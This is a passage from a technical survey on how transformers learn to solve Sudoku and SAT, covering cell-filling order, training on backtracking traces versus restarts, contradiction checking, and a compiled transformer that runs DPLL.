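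*Entropy Can Flow, or It Can Guide. Be Entropy. LEDFlow* (2026) points out that in a puzzle with a single solution, the clues determine every cell. A perfect network would give the right digit probability 1 in any order, so any advantage of one order over another comes from the network's errors. A good order keeps the network from filling in cells while it is likely to get them wrong.

Shah and colleagues' random-order network also trained on cells in every order, yet it got only 54.57% of cells right even when the solver picked them. A good choice of cells raised the share of boards the masked diffusion model solved from 6.88% to 89.49%. The random-order network reads the board as a shuffled list of cells and had to predict positions that were random by design, while the diffusion model reads a grid with every cell in its place. No experiment has changed these features one at a time, so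 it isn't clear which of them matters.

### Learning the order separately

Two groups in 2026 tried to learn an order instead of taking one from a solver or a simple rule. In *Scheduling Thoughts*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first trained a masked diffusion model with about a billion weights on one million puzzles. They then froze it and trained a small second network on 1,000 puzzles to pick the next cell. The small network's reward was the total log-probability that the frozen model gave to the correct digits when the cells were filled in the chosen order. Orders that leave uncertain cells until more of the board is full therefore score better.

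Xu and colleagues used a different collection of puzzles from Kim and colleagues, so the columns below aren't comparable, but each shows how much the choice of cell matters for one fixed network.

| How the program picks the next cell | Kim and colleagues, board accuracy | Xu and colleagues, board accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.88% | 62.7% |
| Shah and colleagues' solver order | not tested | 76.6% |
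| Largest margin | 89.49% | 80.0% |
| Highest probability | 18.51% | 82.0% |
| Learned order | not tested | 91.8% |

The margin rule had a large advantage in Kim and colleagues' experiment but not in Xu and colleagues' experiment, where the simple rules were within two points of each other. The advantage may depend on details of Kim and colleagues' set-up. They solved each puzzle in 50 rounds and added random noise when ranking the cells, while Xu and colleagues filled one cell at a time.

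Solver order did worse here than ordering cells by the network's own confidence. The billion-weight model had trained on randomly hidden cells, so the easiest cells for the solver weren't always the ones the model was best at. After Xu and colleagues trained the model further on one particular order, it reached 97.8% with solver order and 97.5% with the learned one. Either order works well if the network trains on the order it will use.

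The learned order also resembles the solver's to some extent. In an illustrated example, it begins with a naked single. Xu and colleagues report an average agreement of 0.735, where 1 means identical, but only 59% of puzzles had any positive agreement. An average over all the puzzles couldn't then exceed 0.59, so the two figures are inconsistent unless the average excludes some puzzles.

Gritsaev, Katasonov and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generation Order in GFlowNets*, had less success. A GFlowNet builds an answer piece by piece and learns from a score instead of from worked examples. Here the score depended on the number of duplicate digits in the rows, columns and boxes. To make the task easier, the researchers filled in 10% or 30% of the empty cells beforehand.

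Following the Tdoku solver's choice of cells sped up learning. After about 900 training iterations on the easier puzzles, the network trained on that order predicted 98.60% of digits correctly, against 96.46% for reading order and 96.70% for a fixed shuffled order. Each figure comes from a single training run. The network that had to learn its own order learned no faster than those trained on the simple fixed orders, and it settled into filling one box after another. It did substantially better when the researchers instead filled the cell where its digit prediction was most confident, so its digit predictions contained useful information about order that its position choices didn't reflect.

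Gritsaev and colleagues also suggest why random order does so badly in training. On artificial strings in which each symbol usually repeats the one before, networks trained on a single fixed order learned the task in all ten runs, even when that order was a random shuffle, while networks trained on every order at once never learned it in the time allowed.

Choosing the surest cell first can also cause errors, as Kim and No (2026) showed with addition in *The Confidence Shortcut*. When the two digits in a column add up to 9, the column passes on whatever carry arrives from the right, so a long run of such columns makes a digit on the left depend on a column far away. A small masked diffusion model solved every test sum when it wrote the answer from right to left. When it wrote the surest digits first, it made mistakes on 0.8% of sums with runs of at least 28 such columns. It sometimes predicted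 the carry from nearby columns and committed to the result with high confidence.

Training on the partly filled answers that this rule produces raised the error rate on those sums to 9.2%. In mazes with long corridors, the network also did better by eliminating dead ends first than by following its confidence. Following confidence probably does less harm in Sudoku, because a naked single depends only on the 20 cells that share its row, column or box.

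### Tokens and credit for valid moves

Solver order doesn't determine how to write each move or what to do when several moves are equally good. Giannoulis and colleagues replaced the three tokens per cell with one, a number from 111 to 999 whose digits give the row, column and value, so a 4 at R6C2 becomes `624`. A full board then takes 81 tokens instead of 243, which makes training and solving faster. The network also has to compute both the cell and its digit in one forward pass. With three tokens, it has two more passes to compute the digit after it starts naming the cell.

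They also changed the penalty. The usual one is −log p for the single move that the solver happened to write. Giannoulis and colleagues add up −log p over every valid next move:

penalty = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₖ)

For the three hidden singles that open Norvig's grid, the new penalty is lowest when each gets a probability of one third. The usual penalty has the same minimum if the solver shuffles the three moves, so both push the network towards the same behaviour. With the new penalty, the network learns about all three moves at every step instead of one chosen at random. Because it sums over the valid moves, the new penalty also gives more weight to boards with many of them. It requires the solver to list every valid move at every step.

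Giannoulis and colleagues tested both changes by checking whether a network could fill every cell that singles alone can solve. The old format, the one-token format and the one-token format with the new penalty all eventually reached high accuracy, but the version with the penalty became near-perfect much sooner. They measured progress by the number of tokens seen, which favours the shorter format because the same number of tokens covers about three times as many puzzles. Their complete system, which also trains on guesses, solved 99.5% of Shah and colleagues' filtered test puzzles, but too much else had changed to attribute that result to the token format.

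Kniazev and Fijalkow handled ties more simply, by relying on their solver's random order among equally easy moves. Without the shuffling, the network might learn the order in which the solver scans the board from one corner, which is irrelevant to solving Sudoku.

### Choosing an order and spotting a bad one

For a causal transformer, the safest choice is to write cells in the order the solver fills them, with ties broken at random. One token per move is the better default when training time matters, and crediting every valid move is worthwhile if the solver can list them with little computation. Three tokens per move make mistakes easier to diagnose, because the losses for positions and digits can be recorded separately. Without a solver, a reasonable starting point is a masked diffusion model that fills the cell it is most confident about first. Training it further on the order it will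 use should improve it.

Board accuracy alone won't show why a network is failing. The signs below are more specific, and most require only a few hundred test puzzles and a solver that can find the next easy cell.

| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Cell accuracy is around 50% to 60% and almost every board is wrong | The order puts hard cells too early |
| The position penalty stays near the logarithm of the number of empty cells | The order is random, so the positions can't be learned |
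| The position penalty is near zero, but the digit penalty is high early in each sequence | The order is fixed and takes no account of difficulty |
| Accuracy jumps when a solver names the cells, or when beam search is on | The network fills cells well but chooses them badly |
| Accuracy stays low even when a solver names the cells | The network hasn't learned the deductions |
| Most of the easy cells it misses depend on a box | The tokens give the row and column but not the box |
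| Filling the surest cell beats the network's own choice | The network has learned more about digits than about order |

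## Whether to train on guesses and dead ends

Listing cells in the order the solver fills them works as long as the solver can deduce every cell. When its simple rules can't fill any more cells, the solver guesses, and many guesses fail. Whoever prepares the traces then has to decide how to handle the failed guesses.

The five-clause formula A to E shows what the choice involves. The solver's full run takes fifteen tokens, and cutting out both failed branches leaves four:

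```
Full:       D 1 D 2 4 [BT] D 1 -2 3 [BT] -1 D 2 SAT
Shortened:  -1 D 2 SAT
```

In the full trace, the network writes out two contradictions before it sets x1 to false. In the shortened trace, nothing before the `-1` explains it, so the network has to find both contradictions in a single forward pass or guess correctly. But training on the full trace also penalizes the network for not copying the solver's wrong first guess, `D 1`, even if the network could have worked out the right value immediately.

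There are three main ways to handle this:

| What the trace contains | What happens when a guess fails | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every guess, including the failures | The network marks a dead end and tries another value | Long traces, and practice at writing wrong moves |
| Only the decisions that survived | The network can't recover, so a program samples a new attempt or a solver takes over | The network has to guess well without seeing why the alternatives fail |
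| One guess that finishes the instance | The program starts again | It only works when a single guess is enough |

### Traces that keep the failures

Two projects from 2024 trained models on records of search. In *Stream of Search*, Gandhi and colleagues trained a language model on written searches for the number game CountDown, including the mistakes. It was more accurate than a model trained only on correct solutions. Searchformer learned from the steps of A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, on mazes and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Its developers then trained it further on shorter searches that still reached the goal.

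Giannoulis and colleagues took the same approach to Sudoku, using Shah and colleagues' network design. Their solver knows only naked and hidden singles, and it guesses when those run out. After the clues, the trace has a start token `s`, followed by the singles. If these fill the board, the trace ends with `e`. Otherwise it has an `r`, meaning that the rules have run out, then the number of guesses now open, and then the guess itself. If the solver picked R8C7 for its first guess in Norvig's grid, the trace would begin like this:

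```
114 178 195 … s 624 833 861 r 1 879 …
```

After the guess, the solver looks for singles again and guesses one level deeper if it has to. At a contradiction, it writes `d` and backtracks, trying a different digit in the same cell. The solution is the last digit written for each cell, because the successful branch fills every cell that the abandoned branches had filled.

The trained network solved 98.9% of 100,000 random puzzles and 98.9% of the unfiltered Kaggle set, where Shah and colleagues' network solved 67%. The older network had learned more techniques, but its traces could not represent a guess. The new network also trained on far more data, 96 million puzzles (three million steps of 32 puzzles each) compared with 1.8 million for Shah and colleagues, so the guesses may not account for the whole gain.

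Giannoulis and colleagues also tried the method on 1-in-3 SAT, a version of 3-SAT in which exactly one literal in each clause must be true. Their network found a valid assignment for 99.1% of formulas with 25 variables and 15 clauses. This is weaker evidence than the Sudoku result. The generator picks an assignment first and keeps only clauses that fit it, so the network never has to show that a formula has no solution. In the one example trace in the paper, the solver guesses six times without reaching a dead end, and one guess is for a variable that appears in no clause. A network could do well on formulas like that without being good at recovering from mistakes.

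### One guess and a restart

Giannoulis and colleagues then dropped the failed guesses from training. In this version, the network fills in the singles and makes one guess, which the program samples from the network's probabilities. The network then fills in singles again. If that doesn't finish the puzzle, the program starts over and keeps no record of what failed.

The guess therefore has to be a backdoor, meaning a correct digit that lets the network finish the puzzle without getting stuck again. A correct digit that leaves the network stuck a few cells later counts as a failure, just like a wrong digit. The training traces contain only backdoor guesses.

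This version solved 99.8% of random puzzles. The researchers found that about 99.8% of random puzzles have a backdoor, so the network solved nearly everything the method can solve. Restarts cannot solve the rest. The test puzzles came from the researchers' own generator, and collections of deliberately hard puzzles may contain many more that need several guesses.

The researchers attribute the gain over 98.9% to leaving failures out of the training traces. At each guess in the backtracking traces, the training targets included every digit that the rules still allowed, right or wrong, and the tokens after a wrong guess trained the network to continue down a wrong path. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate it. The restart version also gets many independent attempts, while the backtracking version has to finish within one sequence of limited length, and the network's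 method of guessing changed as well.

### A penalty for guesses

If several moves are backdoors, the network needs to find only one of them. Suppose it gives them probabilities p₁ to pₖ. Each attempt then succeeds with probability p₁ + … + pₖ. Attempts are independent, so the average number needed is

expected guesses = 1 / (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ)

Giannoulis and colleagues train the network to minimize the logarithm of this quantity, which is numerically more stable. Their penalty for singles, which sums −log p over the valid moves, instead favours an even spread of probability. That suits singles because the network will have to write all of them eventually. The two penalties can disagree, as in this example with three backdoors:

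| Probabilities of the backdoors | Expected guesses | Summed −log p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 1.11 | 3.6 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.01 | 1.04 | 7.7 |

The second network needs fewer guesses, but the summed penalty, a form of cross-entropy, strongly prefers the first.

The paper uses an extreme example to show how large the difference can get. There are n possible guesses. In two thirds of cases, every guess except n works, and in the remaining third only guess n works. The network can't tell these cases apart. If it ranks guesses by how often each one works, guess n comes last, because each of the others works twice as often. Going down that list takes at least n/3 guesses on average, while trying guess 1 and then guess n takes 4/3.

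A network that restarts without memory gives guess n the same probability on every attempt, so it can't plan to try 1 and then n. With n = 100, minimizing the expected number of guesses gives guess n a probability of 41% and takes 1.9 guesses on average. Minimizing the summed penalty gives it a probability of 0.5% and takes 67 guesses on average. The sum has one term for every guess that works, so a case with 99 working guesses counts far more than a case with one. Dividing each case's penalty by its number of working guesses would bring the average down to 2, so the example shows a problem with the plain sum but not with every form of cross-entropy.

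If the network forgets its failed guesses, it may repeat them. Giannoulis and colleagues prove that the best memoryless strategy needs at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n times as many guesses as the best fixed list. Sudoku has 729 possible placements, so n = 729 and the factor is about 7.

In practice the network did much better than this limit. The baseline was an oracle that correctly fills a random empty cell each time, whether or not it is a backdoor. The median number of guesses was 1.5 with the new penalty, 2.2 with the summed penalty and 2.3 for the oracle. These aren't whole numbers, so they are probably medians of the expected number of guesses per puzzle. If so, about 43% of the empty cells are backdoors in the oracle's median puzzle, and the network trained with the new penalty puts about two thirds of its probability on backdoors in its own median puzzle.

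To help the network guess, the program adds a scratchpad of 81 tokens just before the guess, one for each cell. Training teaches each token to predict the final digit of its cell. Unlike ordinary tokens in the trace, the scratchpad tokens and the guess token can all exchange information. After one forward pass, the program reads off the guess and deletes the scratchpad.

The guess can therefore draw on a tentative solution of the whole board. The scratchpad is trained on finished solutions, not the solver's steps, and the researchers report no scores for the network without it. The network may make few guesses partly because it can solve much of a board in one pass.

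### CountDown and Sudoku on equal budgets

A network that can't backtrack can still start over, so a fair comparison with one that can backtrack should give both the same amount of computation. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison on two games.

In their version of CountDown, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic, using each once, to reach a target. With 96, 11, 78 and 22 and a target of 16, one solution is 96 − 78 = 18, 22 ÷ 11 = 2, and 18 − 2 = 16. The other game was Sudoku, using the Kaggle puzzles.

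For each game, the researchers trained one network on complete searches and another on the same searches cut down to the path that worked. In the CountDown example, the complete search reaches 7, 29, 15 and 29 again before it tries 22 ÷ 11. At test time, the backtracking network wrote one search of up to 4,096 tokens. The solution-only network made many short attempts, and a program checked whether any of them was correct. The budget counted arithmetic operations, and a long search uses more of them per token because each token attends to everything before it.

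The two games gave opposite results. The solution-only network did better on CountDown, and the backtracking network did better on Sudoku.

Qin and colleagues attribute this to the depth of the search. A CountDown solution has three steps, while a Sudoku solution fills 50 or more cells. Depth could matter because an attempt succeeds only if every uncertain choice is correct. If a network makes each such choice correctly 70% of the time, an attempt with three of them succeeds 34% of the time, so the network needs about three attempts on average. With ten, an attempt succeeds 2.8% of the time, and the network needs about 35. A network that can detect a wrong choice soon after making it doesn't have to repeat the earlier ones.

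To test the explanation, the researchers changed the depth of each game. They made CountDown deeper by joining two problems, which shrank the solution-only network's lead and in some cases reversed it. They made Sudoku shallower by filling in ten more cells, which shrank the backtracking network's lead when the networks had 38 million weights, but the results with 17 million weights were unclear. Each test used 200 problems, so small differences could easily be due to chance, but the larger changes support the explanation.

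The searches also differed in quality. The CountDown search solved only 57% of its training problems, because its rule for skipping unpromising branches sometimes discarded the right one, while the Sudoku search solved about 98%. A network that closely copies a poor search will have trouble doing better than it. On CountDown, increasing the backtracking network from 3 million to 144 million weights didn't help, while the solution-only network kept improving. On Sudoku, both networks improved with size.

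Two changes to the traces helped the backtracking network on CountDown. The first mixed 32 search strategies in training, an idea from *Stream of Search*, but the network still did worse than the solution-only network. The second left out the last step of each branch, so the network had to do that step internally. The network trained on these shortened traces solved 124 of 200 problems, compared with 102 for the original, and roughly matched the solution-only network. It missed 19 of the 102 problems the original solved, although Qin and colleagues describe its solved problems as a superset of the original's.

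Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of copying, used no new training problems. It raised the backtracking network's score on CountDown to nearly 70%, above the 57% of the search it had learned from. The solution-only network became much better at getting the answer on its first attempt, but its later attempts became too similar to add much. Training on failures can therefore lead to better results later, even if it does worse at first.

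Giannoulis and colleagues, by contrast, did better after removing the failures, because less had to go right in one attempt. Qin and colleagues' solution-only network had to write a whole Sudoku solution without a mistake, however many uncertain choices it contained. The restart network makes only one guess, aimed at a backdoor, and leaves the rest to simple rules. Giannoulis and colleagues also didn't hold computation equal in their comparison.

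### Recognizing a dead end

Training on failures helps only if the network can tell when it has failed. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) studied this skill separately. An ordinary program did the unit propagation, wrote out the state after each step and flagged any clause that had become false. A transformer with about 6 million weights chose which variable to set and to what value, and decided when to backtrack. The correct rule was simply to backtrack whenever the state showed a contradiction.

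The check works only if the relevant facts are easy to find. In a simpler experiment, a network explored a tree and had to recognize when it had visited all the children of a node. When the record of visits was scattered through the trace, the chance of a completely correct answer fell roughly as r^k, where r is the chance of finding one fact and k is the number of facts. If r is 99%, a check that needs 64 facts succeeds 53% of the time. Listing the visited children beside each decision made the task much easier to learn, but with 64 children it lengthened the trace from 455 tokens to 7,402.

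To detect that a Sudoku cell has no candidates left, the network has to find all nine digits among the cell's 20 neighbours. Those digits may be anywhere in the trace, and the network must ignore any that belong to abandoned branches. Copying out the surviving assignments after each backtrack token (`[BT]`), as Pan and colleagues do in their DPLL traces, makes this easier.

The decision should also depend only on the current state, not on how the solver got there. Phua and colleagues collected 28,420 pairs of identical states with different histories from 3-SAT formulas with 50 variables. A standard causal transformer trained on full traces chose the same next action for both states in only 71% of the pairs.

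When the researchers also deleted the history at every step and gave the transformer only the formula and the current state, the share of formulas it solved fell from 16.5% to 4.8%. A much simpler network trained on the state alone solved 99.2%, so the state contained the information needed. Hand-written rules solved all of these formulas, so the transformer's failures had little to do with how hard the formulas were.

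To remedy this, Phua and colleagues blocked each step from attending to earlier steps. The network then made the same choice in every pair. It solved 93.4% of formulas when the program deleted the history after each step, but only 28.9% when the history stayed in the input. The researchers attribute the lower figure to the long input, which puts tokens at positions the network hadn't seen in training. Randomly dropping parts of the history during training didn't solve the problem.

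The networks often failed to backtrack even when a contradiction was visible. The researchers tested them on a fixed set of states, 113 of which showed a contradiction. The standard transformer, with its history available, assigned backtracking a probability below 50% in 51% of those states, and the masked version did so in 54%. In states without a contradiction, they wrongly backtracked 3% and 9% of the time, respectively.

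Wrong backtracks can do much more damage than missed ones. Phua and colleagues showed this by taking a perfect check, which can detect a dead end before any contradiction appears, and adding errors on purpose:

| Error rate | Formulas solved with false backtracks | Formulas solved with missed dead ends |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | 100% |
| 10% | 89% | 100% |
| 20% | 56% | 100% |
| 30% | 17% | 100% |
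| 50% | 0% | 100% |

A false backtrack throws away a branch that contains a solution, and the search never returns to it. If the path to a solution has M points where this can happen and the error rate is α, the path survives with probability (1 − α)^M. With 20 such points and an error rate of 5%, the probability is 36%. The formulas in the table did better because they often had more than one path to a solution.

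When a network works alongside a solver, missing a dead end only wastes time, because the solver still finds the contradiction later. If a network writes its whole trace without a solver and misses a contradiction, it may carry on and finish with an invalid board. The table therefore applies only to networks working with a solver, because either kind of error can make a network working alone fail.

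Phua and colleagues also tried to train networks to recognize dead ends before any contradiction appeared, but this failed. Depending on the threshold, the networks either never flagged a dead end or flagged so many states that the search cut off good branches and solved fewer formulas. One reason may be that the training traces contained few of the states that the search later reached.

### Surviving decisions with a solver behind them

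Removing failures from the training data is less risky if a solver still runs the search. *Boolean Satisfiability via Imitation Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ImitSAT, in which a transformer suggests guesses to a CDCL solver, which does the propagation, detects contradictions and learns clauses.

To make the training data, they ran the solver MiniSat on random 3-SAT formulas and shortened each run into what they call a KeyTrace. A program goes through the run in order and, whenever the solver backtracks, deletes everything the solver undid and adds the newly forced value as if it were a decision. Suppose the solver sets x4 and x3 true and hits a contradiction, sets x3 false and hits another, then sets x4 false and finishes by setting x1 and x2 true. The KeyTrace keeps only x4 false, x1 true and x2 true, along with any values that followed by unit propagation.

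Replaying these decisions on the same formulas took 4.3% of the original propagation steps and led to 0.2% of the original contradictions. Propagation took about 89% of MiniSat's running time, so the potential saving is large. But a KeyTrace for a satisfiable formula practically contains its solution, so a network that could predict one perfectly for a new formula would solve the formula without searching.

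In ImitSAT, the solver takes only three or five decisions from the network, mostly early in the run, and otherwise chooses variables by its usual method. It also uses that method if the network suggests a variable that already has a value. A bad suggestion can slow the solver down but can't make its answer wrong.

The table gives the median number of propagation steps relative to MiniSat, where 1 means the same number as MiniSat. In the KeyTrace row, the solver replays the decisions from its earlier run.

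| Variables | 5–15 | 16–30 | 31–60 | 61–100 | Exactly 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed KeyTrace | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| ImitSAT, three decisions | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| ImitSAT, five decisions | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The replay saves more as the formulas grow, but ImitSAT's saving stays at roughly a quarter. With 100 variables, five suggestions did worse than three. The network seems to have learned which early decisions tend to help, but that is far from predicting a whole solution.

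Running the network also takes time. MiniSat alone was faster on formulas with 16 to 60 variables, and ImitSAT was faster on those with 61 to 100. Zhang and colleagues used a Python version of MiniSat, which is probably much slower than the original C++ program, so the time saved might not carry over to a fast solver.

### Choosing what to keep

The first thing to measure is the depth of the search, which requires no training. One can take a thousand instances, apply the simple rules until they stop, then try each remaining move followed by the same rules. If nearly all the instances have a backdoor (a single move after which the rules solve the instance), as random Sudokus do, training on backdoors with restarts is the best choice, because each attempt stays short and the network never practises wrong moves. If many instances need several guesses, successful attempts become rare, and traces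 with backtracking become more attractive.

Trace length limits training on guesses and dead ends. The limit Pan and colleagues observed comes to about 6,400 tokens at 50 variables and 205,000 at 100. A record of only the surviving values needs a few hundred tokens at 100 variables, since each variable appears at most once. Leaving out steps the network can reliably do internally also shortens a trace, as Qin and colleagues found with CountDown.

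The reliability of the contradiction check is harder to judge from final scores, so it should be tested separately. The test can use a few thousand states, half with a visible contradiction and half without, each reached by at least two different routes. It should count the missed contradictions, the false backtracks and the cases where the route changes the network's answer. If the network does poorly, writing out the current state after each backtrack may help. A more dependable fix is to have a program check for contradictions. The traces can then leave out the failed branches, and the network only has to suggest guesses.

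## A transformer built to run DPLL, and transformers trained to

A transformer can carry out every step of DPLL, including the check for contradictions, though leaving that check to a program is more cautious. Pan and colleagues proved this by working out suitable weights by hand. A transformer whose weights are constructed rather than trained is called a compiled transformer. They also trained ordinary transformers on DPLL traces, which shows how much of this ability training produces.

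### Clauses and assignments as vectors

With p variables there are 2p literals, so a vector of 2p zeros and ones can record any set of them. A clause's vector has a 1 for each literal in the clause, and a partial assignment's vector has a 1 for each true literal. The table shows the formula A to E from the background section, where p = 4, when the solver has guessed x1 and x2 true.

| | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | ¬x1 | ¬x2 | ¬x3 | ¬x4 |
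|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clause B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Clause C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Clause D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clause E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True literals (a) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Literals that are not false (n) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Literals of assigned variables (s) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

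The vector n includes both literals of any variable that has no value yet. A transformer can compute n and s exactly from a by swapping the two halves of a and adding or subtracting.

The dot product of two such vectors (multiply them entry by entry and add up the results) counts the literals they share. DPLL depends on three facts at each step, and all three come from dot products between the clauses, written c below, and the current state:

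- The assignment satisfies the formula if c·a is at least 1 for every clause.
- The assignment contradicts the formula if c·n is 0 for some clause.
- Unit propagation forces the literals marked in max(min(Σc, 1) − s, 0). The sum runs over the clauses with c·n = 1, and max and min apply to each entry separately.

| Clause | c·a | c·n | c·n after x4 becomes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 |
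| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Clauses C and D contain no true literal, so the assignment doesn't satisfy the formula yet. No clause has a c·n of 0, so there is no contradiction. C and D both have a c·n of 1, so each has one literal left that could make it true. Their vectors add up to (0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 0, 1). Capping the entries at 1, subtracting s and replacing negative entries with 0 leaves (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1), which marks x4 and ¬x4.

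So the formula forces x4 to be both true and false. A person would stop here, but the construction has no rule for this case, so it writes one of the two literals and the contradiction appears one step later. If it writes x4, clause D drops to 0, as in the last column.

Subtracting s removes the false literals ¬x1 and ¬x2, which came in with the clause vectors. It also removes a literal that is already true, which appears when a clause has one true literal and two false ones.

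### Checking every clause in one pass

The network builds these vectors from the input tokens, each of which starts as a vector with a single 1. At the 0 that closes a clause, an attention head averages the tokens since the previous 0, and the small network in the same layer multiplies the average by the number of tokens to recover the sum. At the end of the trace, the same head collects the literals written since the last `[BT]`, which gives the vector a. This works because the trace format repeats the surviving assignments after every `[BT]`.

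An attention head gives every earlier position a score and averages what those positions hold, with weights proportional to e raised to the score. If the network multiplies all the scores by a large number, nearly all the weight goes to the position with the highest score, or is split equally among the positions tied for highest.

To detect a contradiction, a head gives each clause the score −c·n and the start of the sequence a fixed score of −0.5, then returns the value held at the highest-scoring position. Clauses hold the value 1 and the start position holds 0. A clause scores higher than the start position if its c·n is 0, and −1 or lower otherwise, so the head returns 1 exactly when there is a contradiction. The test for a satisfied formula uses a in place of n and swaps the two values.

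For unit propagation, the start position scores −1.5, so the clauses with a c·n of 1 tie for the highest score and the head averages their vectors. In the example, the average of C and D has 0.5 for each of x4 and ¬x4, and 1 for each of ¬x1 and ¬x2. The small network multiplies this average by the number of clauses, here 5, which makes every nonzero entry at least 1. It then applies the cap and subtracts s, leaving only x4 and ¬x4.

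The transformer compares all the clauses with the current state in a single forward pass, however many there are. A conventional program would go through them one after another, or keep an index to avoid doing so. But when one forced value leads to another, the transformer still needs one token for each.

### Choosing the next token

The network writes the token given by the first of these rules that applies:

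1. If the assignment satisfies the formula, write `SAT`.
2. If there is a contradiction and the current assignment contains no guess, write `UNSAT`.
3. If there is a contradiction and the last token is not already `[BT]`, write `[BT]`.
4. If the network is copying after a `[BT]` and has reached the last guess of the previous attempt, write that guess with the opposite sign.
5. If it is still copying, write the next token of the previous attempt.
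6. If unit propagation forces a literal, write that literal.
7. If the last token is not `D`, write `D`.
8. Otherwise, write a literal of a variable that has no value.

In the worked run, the network reaches the state in the table after `D 1 D 2`, and rule 6 outputs `4`. Rule 3 then outputs `[BT]`, rule 5 copies `D 1`, and rule 4 outputs `-2`. The `-2` has no `D` before it because it is no longer a guess.

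Each rule's rank comes from the fixed amount it adds to its token's score. The amounts halve from one rule to the next, from 128 down to 1, so each rule outweighs all the lower ones combined. The paper's formula for the scores gives `[BT]` 64 and `UNSAT` 32, which would stop the network from ever writing `UNSAT`, so anyone rebuilding the network should follow the list or the code instead.

Most of the seven layers do bookkeeping. The first four find the last `[BT]`, the last `D` and the matching position in the previous attempt, and collect the vectors. Layer 5 runs the three checks, layer 6 combines the results, and layer 7 prepares the copying. To read from position k, a head gives each position j the score −(k − j)², which is 0 at k and negative elsewhere. This expands to −k² + 2kj − j², which is a dot product of vectors built from numbers the network already has.

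Rule 8 doesn't specify which variable to guess. The code gives the most weight to unsatisfied clauses that already contain false literals and picks a literal that is common among them. This guess tends to satisfy the clauses that are closest to a contradiction.

### What the theorem guarantees

For any p and c, there is a transformer with 7 layers, 5 attention heads per layer and O(p²) weights that decides whether any 3-SAT formula with at most p variables and c clauses is satisfiable. It writes at most p × 2^(p+1) tokens. The number of weights grows no faster than in proportion to p² because the weights are matrices that turn one vector into another, and each vector has about 2p entries plus some for bookkeeping.

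The token limit equals 2^p attempts of up to 2p tokens each, enough to write every variable's value with a `D` in front of it. The limit doesn't depend on the number of clauses because each pass covers all of them.

Actual traces are far shorter than the proven limit, as the earlier comparison at 20 variables showed. Ignoring the factor p in both, the limit doubles with every added variable, while the observed ceiling of 8p × 2^(0.08p) doubles about every twelve variables. The limit allows for formulas where propagation hardly ever helps, but on random formulas propagation cuts off most branches early. The ceiling is a curve drawn above measurements on formulas with 4 to 20 variables, so it might not hold for much larger ones.

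The result is non-uniform, meaning that there is a different network for each maximum formula size. The network for 20 variables has no token for x21 and no entry for it in its vectors, whereas a single ordinary DPLL program accepts formulas of any size.

Numerical precision also limits the input size a network can handle. Attention never gives lower-scoring positions a weight of exactly zero, so a little of their content leaks into the average. A longer input has more of these positions, and the network needs larger parameters to suppress them.

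Pan and colleagues point to this dependence on size when they discuss why their trained networks fail on formulas larger than those in training. The theorem only weakly supports that explanation, because it describes one way of building a network and doesn't rule out a single network that handles every size. They note in their review of earlier work that other researchers had already proved that transformers can imitate a Turing machine, the standard model of a general-purpose computer, if they write at least one token for each step of the machine.

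Some compiled networks do work on inputs of any length. *ALTA*, a programming language with a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights, provides networks that do this for addition and for parity (whether a list contains an odd number of ones) without writing out intermediate steps. Both tasks are far easier than SAT, though, and require no search.

### PARAT and the compiled network

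The full construction has dozens of intermediate quantities, and the paper gives only a high-level argument that they all fit into seven layers. Pan and colleagues therefore built the network and ran it. Their tool, PARAT, converts a program into the weights of a transformer that computes the same thing. The program must be written in a restricted form of Python that has array operations but no loops or branches that depend on the data.

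PARAT works out how quantities depend on each other and reduces each one to an attention head, a small network or a linear map. It then assigns them to layers in dependency order and gives each quantity its own part of the vectors that pass between layers. To help find mistakes, it can run the program exactly, in its reduced form, or as the finished network.

Tracr, an earlier compiler, is a poor fit for an algorithm of this size because it represents a position by a vector with one entry for each possible position. A sequence of 850 tokens therefore needs 850 entries for every quantity that refers to a position, and combining two such quantities takes a lookup table whose size grows with the cube of the sequence length. PARAT instead stores a position as a single number.

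The compiled network handles formulas with up to 20 variables and 88 clauses. It was tested on 51 sets of 2,000 formulas each, one set for every size from 4 to 20 variables under each of three sampling methods, and it was correct on all 102,000.

They also varied the factor that multiplies the attention scores. On the marginal sets, where formulas come in nearly identical pairs, the network made no errors once the factor reached 17.5. At lower values it made errors, and made more of them on formulas with more variables, as one would expect if leakage from the losing positions was the cause.

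### What training achieves on the same sizes

The compiled network shows that some weights make a transformer run DPLL. To test whether training finds such weights, Pan and colleagues made six training sets of 500,000 formulas each, half of them satisfiable. For each of three sampling methods, one set had formulas with 6 to 10 variables and another had formulas with 11 to 15. A solver wrote a trace for every formula in the notation the compiled network uses. There are more than 10^56 formulas with six variables alone, so memorizing can't explain a trained model's success.

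The networks followed the design of Llama, a family of language models from Meta. The smaller had 6 layers and 70 million weights. The larger had 12 layers and either 160 million weights, according to the main text, or 140 million, according to the appendix. Both could process at most 850 tokens. A 20-variable formula takes up to 352 of them, which leaves about 500 for the trace, just above the observed ceiling.

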